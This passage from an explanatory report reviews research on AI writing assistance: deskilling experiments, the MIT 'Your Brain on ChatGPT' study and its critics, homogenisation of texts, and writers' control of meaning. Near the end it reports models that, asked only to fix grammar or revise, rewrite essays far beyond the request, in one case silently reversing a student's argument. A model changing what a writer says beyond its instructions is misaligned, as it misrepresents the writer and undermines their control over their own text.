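The fixed session probably also improved the results for AI. Students couldn't leave early, and those with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time on writing and a larger share on reading and searching. At home, many would have stopped working sooner. Contractor and Reyes accept this, and don't conclude that AI will increase learning overall.

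In Fan and colleagues' experiment on essay revision, AI improved the writers' essays but not their learning. A teacher who sees essays improve after students get a chatbot can't tell from those essays whether the students' own writing has improved.

### The MIT study of brain activity

The best-known study of AI and essay writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in June 2025. In the study, 54 students from the Boston area wrote essays on topics from the SAT, a US college entrance test (WBUR, 2025). One group used ChatGPT, another used Google and the third had no tools. While they wrote, an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded electrical activity in their brains through sensors on the scalp.

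Each group had 18 people, who kept the same tool for three sessions. Only 18 people in total came back for a fourth. In that session, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

In the first three sessions, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. *Time* reports that they put in less effort with each essay and were often copying and pasting by the end. Some of the differences remained when they wrote without ChatGPT in the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced brain engagement "cognitive debt" (*PAUSE*, 2026).

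The findings got a lot of attention, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into a small experiment. In the most detailed criticism, *Commentary on Kosmyna*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the researchers for starting this work but think they claimed too much.

They estimate that the study needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which requires fewer people. But the fourth session had only 18, and some comparisons of essay topics relied on two to four essays per group. Small studies miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find.

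For the brain results, Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses on pairs of sensors. Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell how the original team had chosen these analyses or accounted for their number. If no real effects existed, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still appear significant at the usual 5% threshold. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this where they made multiple comparisons, but they don't give enough detail for others to check.

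Even a real drop in brain connectivity could have several causes, such as a change in strategy or lower motivation. The pattern was also inconsistent. In one band of brain-wave frequencies, the ChatGPT group seems to have had more of the connections the researchers counted than the group without tools.

The quoting test has a simpler problem, since people who paste in a sentence have less reason to remember it than people who wrote it. Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning, and would have preferred to see whether people could explain their arguments. Kosmyna and colleagues asked about this but didn't report the answers. Their paper also gives conflicting accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The Google group quoted about as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more outside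 help creates more debt.

The study makes it plausible that people think less about an essay when ChatGPT writes much of it, but it doesn't show that the participants became worse writers. Lira and colleagues point out that it didn't test writing skill without assistance. The fourth session came closest to such a test, but no group in it kept writing without tools on the familiar topics, so practice and familiarity could have affected the results.

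### Giving up when the help stops

The strongest experiments showing harm tested skills other than writing. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026; not the team that built Writor) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Two were about fractions and one was about reading comprehension, so they are only indirect evidence about writing.

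The better of the two fraction experiments recruited 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems alone. One group then did harder problems with GPT-5, which would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". The other group did the same problems without AI. The first group then lost access to GPT-5 without warning, and both groups did three more problems.

People who had lost the assistant solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% in the other group (d = −0.20). An earlier version of the experiment found a much bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in it. They had dropped anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, and people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The final sample excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The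 later experiment screened people with the three easy problems before anyone had AI.

The reading experiment gave 201 participants SAT practice questions. After losing access to the assistant, people who had used it answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% in the other group (d = −0.42). They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%. In the better of the two fraction experiments, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

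Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel slow. This is plausible, especially as participants had little reason to persist. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, and they could skip questions without penalty.

It is much less likely that fifteen minutes with AI made people forget fractions they already knew, and the group without AI had also practised more. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing what people retain after AI helps them check facts, Trattner (2026) stresses that doing worse than people who practised isn't the same as getting worse. A writer who has AI draft emails for a month might fall behind a colleague who writes their own, yet still write as well as before.

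The harm was mostly among people who took answers directly from the AI. In the better fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it this way, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

That result suggests that hints are safe but doesn't prove it, because people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 who said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI, although both groups had practised in almost the same way. AI can't have caused that gap, so it must come from chance or from differences between the people. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between those who took answers and those who took hints.

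In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), the researchers decided what kind of help students got. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. GPT-4 improved practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions, which largely prevented the harm.

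### Does coaching protect a writer's skill?

Bastani's results suggest that AI should coach people and leave the work to them, as writing tutors do. This is also the strictest version of the supplement view. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including Bastani's, that steered some learners towards using AI this way through hints, written advice or a structured series of prompts. In four of the six, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

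But coaching can also backfire. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on creative thinking with 1,100 people. In one, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tyre. For the first three objects, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas, and a third worked alone. Everyone then played a computer game for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without AI.

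The people who had seen strategies now came up with ideas that were less original than those of people who had always worked alone. The people who had seen ready-made ideas showed no clear difference.

The other experiment used word puzzles with a single answer. For example, the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" is "book". GPT-4o gave one group the answers and another group hints in the form of lists of related words. On later puzzles without AI, the group that had received hints scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had never had help. The group that had received answers did about as well as people who had never had help.

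In both experiments, the people who were coached did worst. But this was a poor imitation of coaching. GPT-4o gave people a block of advice without seeing what they had written, and they had only a minute or two to read it and do the task. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may have tired or distracted them. A tutor who asks why the jars get more space than the father is responding to a particular draft and has time to wait for an answer.

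Neither task is writing, although writing involves coming up with ideas. The results still matter for a tool like Writor, because its designers can't assume that people will learn just because the tool doesn't write for them.

Writers may also benefit from working alone before they ask AI for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Some could have AI reveal the position of one object for a small penalty. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. After the researchers accounted for that share, the number of requests made no clear difference. Participants chose when to ask, so more determined people may have both worked alone for longer and learned more. But the result fits the advice to finish a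 draft before showing it to a chatbot.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they tested different skills, gave different kinds of help and tested people at different times.

| Task | Help from AI | When people worked without AI | Result compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | A rewritten letter | Minutes later and the next day | Better (d = 0.38 and 0.41) |
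| Essay on a new subject | Any use of a chatbot | A week later | Probably better (d = 0.24) |
| Fractions | Full answers on request | Immediately | Slightly worse (d = −0.20) |
| Reading questions | Full answers on request | Immediately | Worse (d = −0.42) |
| Unusual uses for objects | A list of ideas | Minutes later | No clear difference |
| Unusual uses for objects | A list of strategies | Minutes later | Less original |
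| School mathematics | Unrestricted GPT-4 | In a later exam | 17% lower |

The effect on skill depends partly on the task, because only some answers show how to reach them. Seeing that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2 doesn't teach anyone to subtract fractions, but seeing a clumsy paragraph next to a clear version shows what the editor did. For a similar reason, Lira and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to mathematics or programming.

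A finished essay shows how the writer phrased and ordered the points, but not the plans and discarded ideas behind it. People can therefore probably learn more from AI-written examples about tidying a sentence than about finding something to say, though no experiment has tested this directly.

People generally did worst afterwards when AI gave them answers they could use without understanding. The cover letters look like an exception, since the tool rewrote the whole letter. But participants had just learned the principles behind the changes and knew they would have to apply them next. People who ask a chatbot to fix an email at work usually haven't had a lesson first and don't expect a test afterwards.

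Which learners benefit is less clear. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to see why a draft was good. In the Argentine business-email experiment, though, people with less education did slightly better afterwards. Lira and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on education or initial writing skill.

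Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments that tested people without AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from using it. But the experiments were in subjects such as mathematics, programming and languages, and many of the tools were specially designed for teaching, so the average is weak evidence of what happens to someone who has an ordinary chatbot write their reports.

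### The missing long-term evidence

Studies so far have tested writing skill only within about a week of AI use. No trial seems to have randomly assigned writers to work with or without AI for months and then compared how well they wrote alone.

Studies that follow writers for longer measure their reactions and confidence rather than their skill. Over a semester, Karjus and colleagues collected almost 3,000 sets of essays, AI feedback and reactions to it from Estonian students. The data show whether the students found the feedback useful, but the study had no comparison group without AI and didn't test the students' unaided writing. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot that measured Korean students' confidence, which is a poor guide to skill. The students grew more confident when AI helped with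 ideas and less confident when it helped with sentences.

Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, cite a few studies in which students' English writing improved modestly when they used AI tools alongside teaching. Their own pilot, in which 24 students each wrote one short essay, compared limited with unlimited access to a chatbot but did not test how the students later wrote without it. AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the subject. Much of the relevant work is in economics, education and research on how people use computers.

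The longest studies are of schoolwork. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that covers 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. According to Contractor and Reyes, students who rushed their homework accounted for most of the drop, while AI users who spent as long on it as non-users did equally well in exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* followed a commercial mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release and concluded that students spent less time on their problems and learned less from them.

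These studies did not randomly assign students to use AI, so other changes in the students' lives or schools could explain some of the decline. But the studies do cover work at home, where students can stop as soon as they finish, while people in short laboratory experiments have to stay until the session ends. If students use AI mainly to finish early, they may lose more skill than the experiments suggest.

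These are also studies of people who were still learning. A journalist with 20 years' experience already has the skill, but could lose it through lack of practice. The nearest evidence is a study, cited by Trattner, of doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI to help spot them, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared results before and after AI arrived, so something else may have caused the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from writing an article.

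Researchers could test whether using AI weakens experienced writers' skill by randomly assigning some writers to draft with AI for a year and others to draft alone. They would test both groups without AI at the start and end. If the AI group wrote worse at the end than at the start, and the other group didn't, that would be good evidence of deskilling. If the AI group improved, but less than the other group, its members would have missed some practice without losing skill. The final test should come some time after the AI group stops using the tool, because results from the first day without it might mostly reflect irritation. It should also include pieces for which writers have to find their own subject, since a task like a cover letter wouldn't test that ability.

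## Does AI assistance make writing more alike?

Even if practising with an AI tool helps each applicant write a better cover letter, the letters may become more alike. Researchers can't detect this by testing each applicant separately, so they have to compare the letters with each other.

### How researchers measure similarity

Counting shared words is one way to compare two texts, but it misses similar ideas expressed in different words. "Our boiler broke three weeks ago" and "The flat has had no heating since early March" are nearly the same complaint but share no words. Most studies therefore use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 in one OpenAI model) that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

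It helps to picture each list as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

To get A · B, multiply the first number in A by the first in B, the second by the second and so on, then add the results. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

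Suppose three people write stories about clearing out a garage, and each story's embedding has only two numbers, one for sadness and one for humour. (The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such a clear meaning.) Story A is (3, 4), story B is (4, 3) and story C, a pure comedy, is (0, 5). Each arrow has a length of 5, which for story A is the square root of 9 + 16.

| Pair | Calculation | Similarity |
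|---|---|---|
| A and B | (3×4 + 4×3) ÷ (5×5) | 0.96 |
| A and C | (3×0 + 4×5) ÷ (5×5) | 0.80 |
| B and C | (4×0 + 3×5) ÷ (5×5) | 0.60 |

The average similarity across the three pairs is 0.79. Researchers can also score each story by its average similarity to the other two, which gives 0.88 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.70 for C, the most unusual story.

Suppose the author of story C is unhappy with it and uses a chatbot to turn it into a bittersweet story at (4, 3). The average similarity rises to 0.97. If readers rated A and B at 7 out of 10, and C's rating rises from 5 to 7, the average rating goes up and no story gets worse, but a reader who wanted a comedy no longer has one.

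Similarity scores from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the embedding model and on how much the task itself makes texts alike. Embeddings also mix meaning with style, and researchers haven't agreed on which model to use. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) therefore checks its results with seven embedding models and four measures based on wording.

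### Better stories, less variety

Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

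Readers rated the stories 5.4% more novel when writers could get one idea from AI, and 8.1% more novel when they could get up to five, than when they had no AI ideas. They also rated the stories 3.7% and 9.0% higher, respectively, on what Doshi and Hauser call usefulness, which is roughly how well a story suited its audience and how publishable it seemed.

Before writing, everyone listed ten words that were as different from each other as possible, a quick test of creativity. Writers who did badly on this test gained most from AI. With up to five AI ideas, their stories were 10.7% more novel and up to 26.6% better written, level with those of writers who had done well. The most creative writers gained almost nothing, though they asked for ideas just as often.

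The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the average embedding of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* calls the 0.87-point rise a 10.7% increase in similarity, which makes it sound larger than it was. The 10.7% is a percentage of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories by people working alone.

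*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) explains the result by comparing it to the popular decorating tip of hanging a mirror opposite a window. The tip may improve every room and be new to each owner, but the rooms start to look alike. In the story experiment, GPT-4 generated all the ideas on a topic from the same prompt, so an idea that was new to one writer was often similar to those other writers received. The finished stories stayed close to these ideas.

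Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves but the group ends up worse off. Job applicants who all polish their letters with a chatbot face the same dilemma. Hauser warned of a "downward spiral" in which better ratings lead writers to use AI more and their stories lose more variety.

Whether writers face this dilemma depends on how readers judge their stories. Each reader in the experiment saw only six stories, so readers didn't mark a story down for resembling a hundred others. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions may tire of the same plot, which would give writers a selfish reason to avoid it.

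### How large is the effect?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies comparing creative work done with and without generative AI. On average, AI made the work more alike. The conference paper on this analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334 across its 61 results.

This effect is between small and medium. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average text written with AI is closer to the rest of its group than about 63% of texts written without AI are to theirs. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. In a random pair with one text from each group, the one written with AI would be the more typical about 59% of the time. A person reading a handful of texts would probably not notice the difference. These percentages are rough because the studies measured similarity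 in different ways, and some relied on experts' ratings of variety.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the loss of variety was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. There was no clear difference between writing, visual art and open-ended tasks like listing uses for a paperclip. A few studies that compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common also found a small loss of variety.

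An earlier meta-analysis found a much larger effect. infoDOCKET's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) reports its estimate for variety as g = −0.86, where g is almost the same measure as d. By that estimate, the average text written with AI would be more typical than about 80% of those written without it. But variety was only one of three questions the earlier analysis covered, so the estimate may rest on few of its 28 studies. The newer analysis looked only at similarity and could include more recent studies, so its smaller figure is the better guide. The difference between the two averages also suggests that the effect varies a lot with the task and the tool.

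### Varied words, similar ideas

The ideas in people's writing may also be growing more alike outside the laboratory. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later essays used a wider variety of words but a narrower range of ideas, both within each essay and across applicants.

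For example, one applicant might write that a grandfather's workshop "smelled of cedar and patience", and another that a grandmother's kitchen "hummed with quiet devotion". The two essays share few words, but both may explain that small acts of care taught the writer perseverance.

When people write by themselves, varied words and varied ideas usually go together. Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or even reversed in AI writing. Readers still seem to treat varied words as a sign of varied ideas, since they judged the later essays more creative because of their vocabulary. They did so even when considering many essays together, which should have made the repeated ideas easier to spot.

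Comparing application essays from before and after 2022 can't show that AI caused the change. The US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, for instance, may have affected what applicants wrote about, and minority applicants' essays changed the most. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas.

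AI can also make style more uniform. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three language models rewrite thousands of texts by people. Variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), although most of the rewritten texts meant nearly the same as the originals. The models included GPT-3.5, which is now old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current tools.

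*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which GPT-5 mini rewrote 1,375 student essays using three different prompts. Variation in how the essays connected their points fell by 70% to 78%, but the range of perspectives grew. A prompt that asked for specific improvements, such as counterarguments, also increased variation in how deeply the essays argued. No students took part in the rewriting, so these results show what would happen if students accepted everything the model produced.

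Anyone who claims that AI makes writing more alike should therefore specify whether they mean vocabulary, style, structure or ideas.

### Would it help to use different chatbots?

People's writing might become more alike even if some used ChatGPT and others used Claude or Gemini, because different models tend to give similar answers. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave the same creativity tests to people and to a range of language models (102 people and 22 models, according to Dolan). On most tests, a single model did as well as the average person or slightly better. But the models' answers were much more alike than people's answers were, even after Wenger and Kenett allowed for differences such as how the answers were structured. When they made the models choose words more randomly to get more variety, the models produced nonsense.

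The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a similar result from a team led by Liwei Jiang. The team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, in which time was either a river or a weaver.

One likely reason is that companies train their models on much of the same text. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, adds that training favours common phrases over rare ones, and that post-training narrows the range further by rewarding the kinds of answer most graders prefer. Switching from one popular chatbot to another may therefore add little variety.

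However, these tests compared people writing alone with models writing alone. A person who asks a model for a metaphor about time can reject suggestions such as a river or a weaver, so texts that people write with AI may be less alike than the AI's suggestions.

### Does the similarity last after people stop using AI?

*Bland new world*, a feature *Nature* published in September 2026, covers researchers' worry that AI is making culture and thought more uniform, as well as individual texts. If AI has changed how people think, their ideas should stay more alike even when they work without it.

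Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 students. For five days, about half of them used ChatGPT for creative tasks, such as listing uses for everyday objects or inventing new features for virtual reality glasses. The others did the same tasks alone. Everyone then worked without AI the next day, and again about a month later.

The students who used ChatGPT had better ideas than the others while they had the tool, but about equally good ones after they lost it. However, their ideas were still more alike a month later. When both groups listed uses for a sponge, the average similarity was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others, though it had been almost the same at the start (0.35 and 0.36). The former users may have remembered the kinds of answers ChatGPT tended to give.

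This is a small difference from a small experiment, and listing uses for a sponge is very different from writing an essay. Jo and Raghavan also point out that similarity scores within a group aren't independent, because each text is part of many comparisons, so standard tests can make a result look more certain than it is. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of a lasting effect in the few studies that had looked for one, but they consider the evidence preliminary.

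### What people do with an AI draft

Many experiments limit how people can use AI, for example by giving them an idea but no chance to discuss it. Jo and Raghavan let people use an ordinary chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, as they liked. In one experiment, 200 people planned a short story without AI and then had about 20 minutes to write it. In another, 400 people had about nine minutes to write a product pitch for a digital camera. Half of the people in each experiment could use the chatbot and had to do so at least once. Within both halves, some people could earn a bonus for originality and the rest for technical quality.

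Of those with the chatbot, 91% asked for at least one complete draft of the story, and 83% for one of the pitch. The drafts were strikingly alike, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged. They rewrote parts of it, asked for changes or started again. The embedding models rated the AI's first drafts as 43% more similar to each other, on average, than the final texts, so the writers' revisions had restored much of the variety.

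In 19 of 28 comparisons, texts written with AI were still clearly more alike than texts written without it. In the story experiment, the difference in wording had almost disappeared by the end, but a difference remained in the embeddings, which also reflect plot and style. The college essays also had varied wording but similar ideas.

Rewarding originality restored some variety. In the camera experiment, people with AI wrote more varied pitches when they competed to be original than when they aimed for quality, as measured by six of the seven embedding models. Stories also tended to be more varied with the reward, but that experiment was too small to be sure. Even with the reward, people with AI wrote less varied texts than people working alone. The reward also slightly lowered technical quality.

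People aiming for originality mainly kept less of the AI's text. In the camera experiment, the median writer in this group took about 67% of the pitch's three-word phrases from the AI, compared with 87% for those aiming for quality. In the story experiment, people who kept little AI text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI, although most of them had also asked the AI for a draft. Spending more time on prompts didn't produce a similar gain in variety. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so they don't seem to have learned to avoid the problem. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because people chose how much AI text to keep.

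Jo and Raghavan suggest that competition may limit homogenisation in real life, since college applicants, for example, want to stand out. But Moon and colleagues found that ideas in admissions essays narrowed despite the competition. Rewarding originality preserves variety only if the people reading the essays can recognise it, and readers mistook a rich vocabulary for creativity.

### Varied personas, second assistants and human ideas

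Wan and Kalman tried giving writers more varied ideas to start from. They had ChatGPT invent ten personas, imaginary authors with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking. One was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loved comedy and technology. A model then wrote 30 story plots as each persona. The stories people wrote from these plots were as varied as those by people without AI.

The plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 87.4 for plots from the same persona. When Wan and Kalman gave GPT-4 the prompt from the original story experiment 30 times, the similarity of the plots averaged 91.0. The personas may not explain the whole difference, because the persona plots came from a newer model, GPT-4o, which wrote each persona's plots in response to a single request and so could avoid repeating itself.

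The same benefit may also be hard to get outside an experiment, because the researchers chose who got which plots. A writer at home has little reason to ask for an unusual persona, and if many people asked for the same one, such as Carlos, their stories might become alike again. A company could avoid this by giving each user a different persona automatically, though some users might not want one.

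Using two AI assistants instead of one might keep essays from becoming more alike. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write two short essays. One group had no AI, another had either Claude or ChatGPT, and a third had both, with different roles. On a creative essay, for example, one assistant commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure. The essays' main points were slightly more alike with one assistant than with none (similarity scores of 0.748 and 0.735), but with two assistants the score was 0.737, almost the same as without AI.

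The gap between one assistant and two could be due to chance, and if it is real, the experiment can't show whether the second assistant or the separate roles caused it. People with two assistants were also more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

Kumar and colleagues told AI assistants to give brief feedback and suggestions, not solutions, but the ideas of people who used a single assistant still became slightly more alike. This is a problem for people who think AI should only criticise a text. However, participants could also ask the assistants questions, and one got a list of arguments this way, so some of the ideas came straight from the AI.

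AI seems to make writing more alike when it writes the draft than when it helps with a person's own. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) in which adverts became 60% more similar when AI ghostwrote them and 32% more similar when AI reviewed what people had written.

How much AI makes writing alike also depends on whether the ideas come from people or from AI. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article by Doshi, Hauser and other researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an experiment based on the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. AI reduced variety when it suggested captions, but not when it only helped to choose between captions that people had thought of. In an experiment on stories, people who came up with the ideas and had AI draft them produced almost as much variety as people working alone. Stories were more alike when AI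 took part throughout, and most alike when it led the writing and people only approved the result.

So a writer who supplies the ideas may be able to let AI write many of the sentences without much loss of variety. This supports the approach of the editor in Cleveland, whose reporters gather the facts and let AI write the story. It is harder to apply to a personal essay like the one about the garage, because the writer found his main idea only as he wrote.

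### When does a loss of variety matter?

Similarity does no harm in some texts, such as the letter about the boiler. Others, such as safety instructions, are better for being alike, because people can follow a familiar form faster. Inoshita and colleagues suggest that some uniformity may also help student essays, if it means that more of them connect their points clearly. A job applicant writing in a second language may be glad to sound like everyone else.

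Variety matters more when someone is choosing from a set of texts or building on them. A publisher looking for a new kind of novel needs one remarkable manuscript more than a hundred competent ones. The same is true of product ideas. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the example of the Post-it Note, which came from a failed glue.

Even a slight drop in variety could remove many of the most unusual texts. Suppose that stories vary along a bell curve and that AI makes the spread 10% smaller. Stories more than three of the original standard deviations from the average would fall from about 27 in 10,000 to about 9. If AI also led people to write three times as many stories, the number of unusual ones would stay about the same, but readers would have to search through three times as many stories to find them. An average similarity score can't show whether unusual stories are becoming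 rarer or whether people are writing more.

Some researchers are more worried about the effect on society. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, psychologists and computer scientists at the University of Southern California argue that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. They also worry that people who don't use AI will feel pressure to write like those who do. Since the models tend to reflect the language and values of rich Western societies, people from elsewhere may have to change their writing most to fit in. That might help explain why admissions essays changed most among minority applicants, but those applicants may also have used AI more.

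Ghafouri argues that a period of convergence could eventually lead to more new ideas. If specialists in different fields write more alike, outsiders can understand their work more easily and combine ideas for the first time. Variety would fall at first and then rise, as it may have done after printing gave scholars a shared set of fixed texts. For this to happen, people would have to treat AI text as raw material. If they accepted it as is, and companies trained new models on the results, variety might keep falling.

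Ghafouri's argument is so far only a theory, and one of its other historical examples, interchangeable parts, shows a weakness in it. Manufacturers standardized screws and bolts so that they could build many different machines from them. A shared style or structure might help writers in a similar way, by making unfamiliar ideas easier to borrow. But if the ideas themselves become alike, writers have less to combine. In the admissions essays, the vocabulary grew more varied while the ideas converged, which is the opposite of what would support the theory.

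## Can a writer use AI and keep control of what the text says?

A writer can lose control of meaning in a single letter, for example when a chatbot drops a tenant's threat to stop paying rent, whereas a loss of variety only shows up when someone compares many texts. People who favour AI as a supplement expect the writer to catch changes like this. Their view therefore depends on how much AI changes a text when someone asks for limited help, and on how well writers notice the changes.

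### Essays that stop taking sides

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. In the chatbot group, 28 people generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to have it generate their essay at all. The other 27 were heavy users.

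Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and cited more statistics and experts, while people who wrote without AI drew more on personal experience.

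Compared with people who wrote without AI, heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. But they were about as satisfied with the result and found the writing about as hard, so some of them had probably noticed the loss and accepted it. They were paid $8 to write on an assigned topic, though, and might have been less accepting if they were writing for their own purposes, such as a letter to their landlord.

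Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but people chose whether to use it heavily. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a chatbot write, and might have written a neutral essay anyway. The questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits but not about money, so nobody can check what the heavy users thought beforehand. A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who didn't, because those groups were assigned at random. The 68.9% figure instead leaves out the 28 lighter users.

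The lighter users wrote essays that resembled those written without AI, and they felt about as creative and as much themselves as people in the comparison group. This is consistent with limited help having limited effects, although these people had chosen how to use the tool. Even light use could be substantial. One person asked the chatbot how to make a draft clearer, then used its new opening almost word for word and a sentence from its suggested conclusion.

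### When AI revises a finished draft

A writer who finishes a draft before asking AI for help should keep more control over what the text says. To test this, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the AI revisions with the students' own.

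The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions. The models made much larger changes, and all three pushed the essays in a similar direction, often towards supporting self-driving cars. When the researchers asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students typically changed their use of any type of word by less than 5%. The models also removed personal touches. One student had joked that the cars sounded like something out of *Back to the Future*, and Gemini reduced this to "futuristic fiction".

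The most striking example came from a request to fix grammar. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The reversed reason no longer supports the conclusion, but the new version reads smoothly enough that a tired student might not notice.

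Not every grammar check is likely to rewrite an argument. In the main tests, the models received the expert's comments along with the request to fix grammar, and some comments conflicted with that request by asking for better claims or evidence. Without the comments, the grammar revisions stayed much closer to the originals. On one embedding measure, the shift in meaning fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini.

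The results for "minimal edits" also need care, because the prompt told the models to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. Without the expert's comments, this prompt moved Gemini's revisions about nine times as far from the originals as the grammar request did on a second embedding measure (0.347 against 0.039), and GPT-5 mini's nearly five times as far. Narrow wording seems to help a lot, so a writer who only wants the commas fixed should ask for that and leave out other advice.

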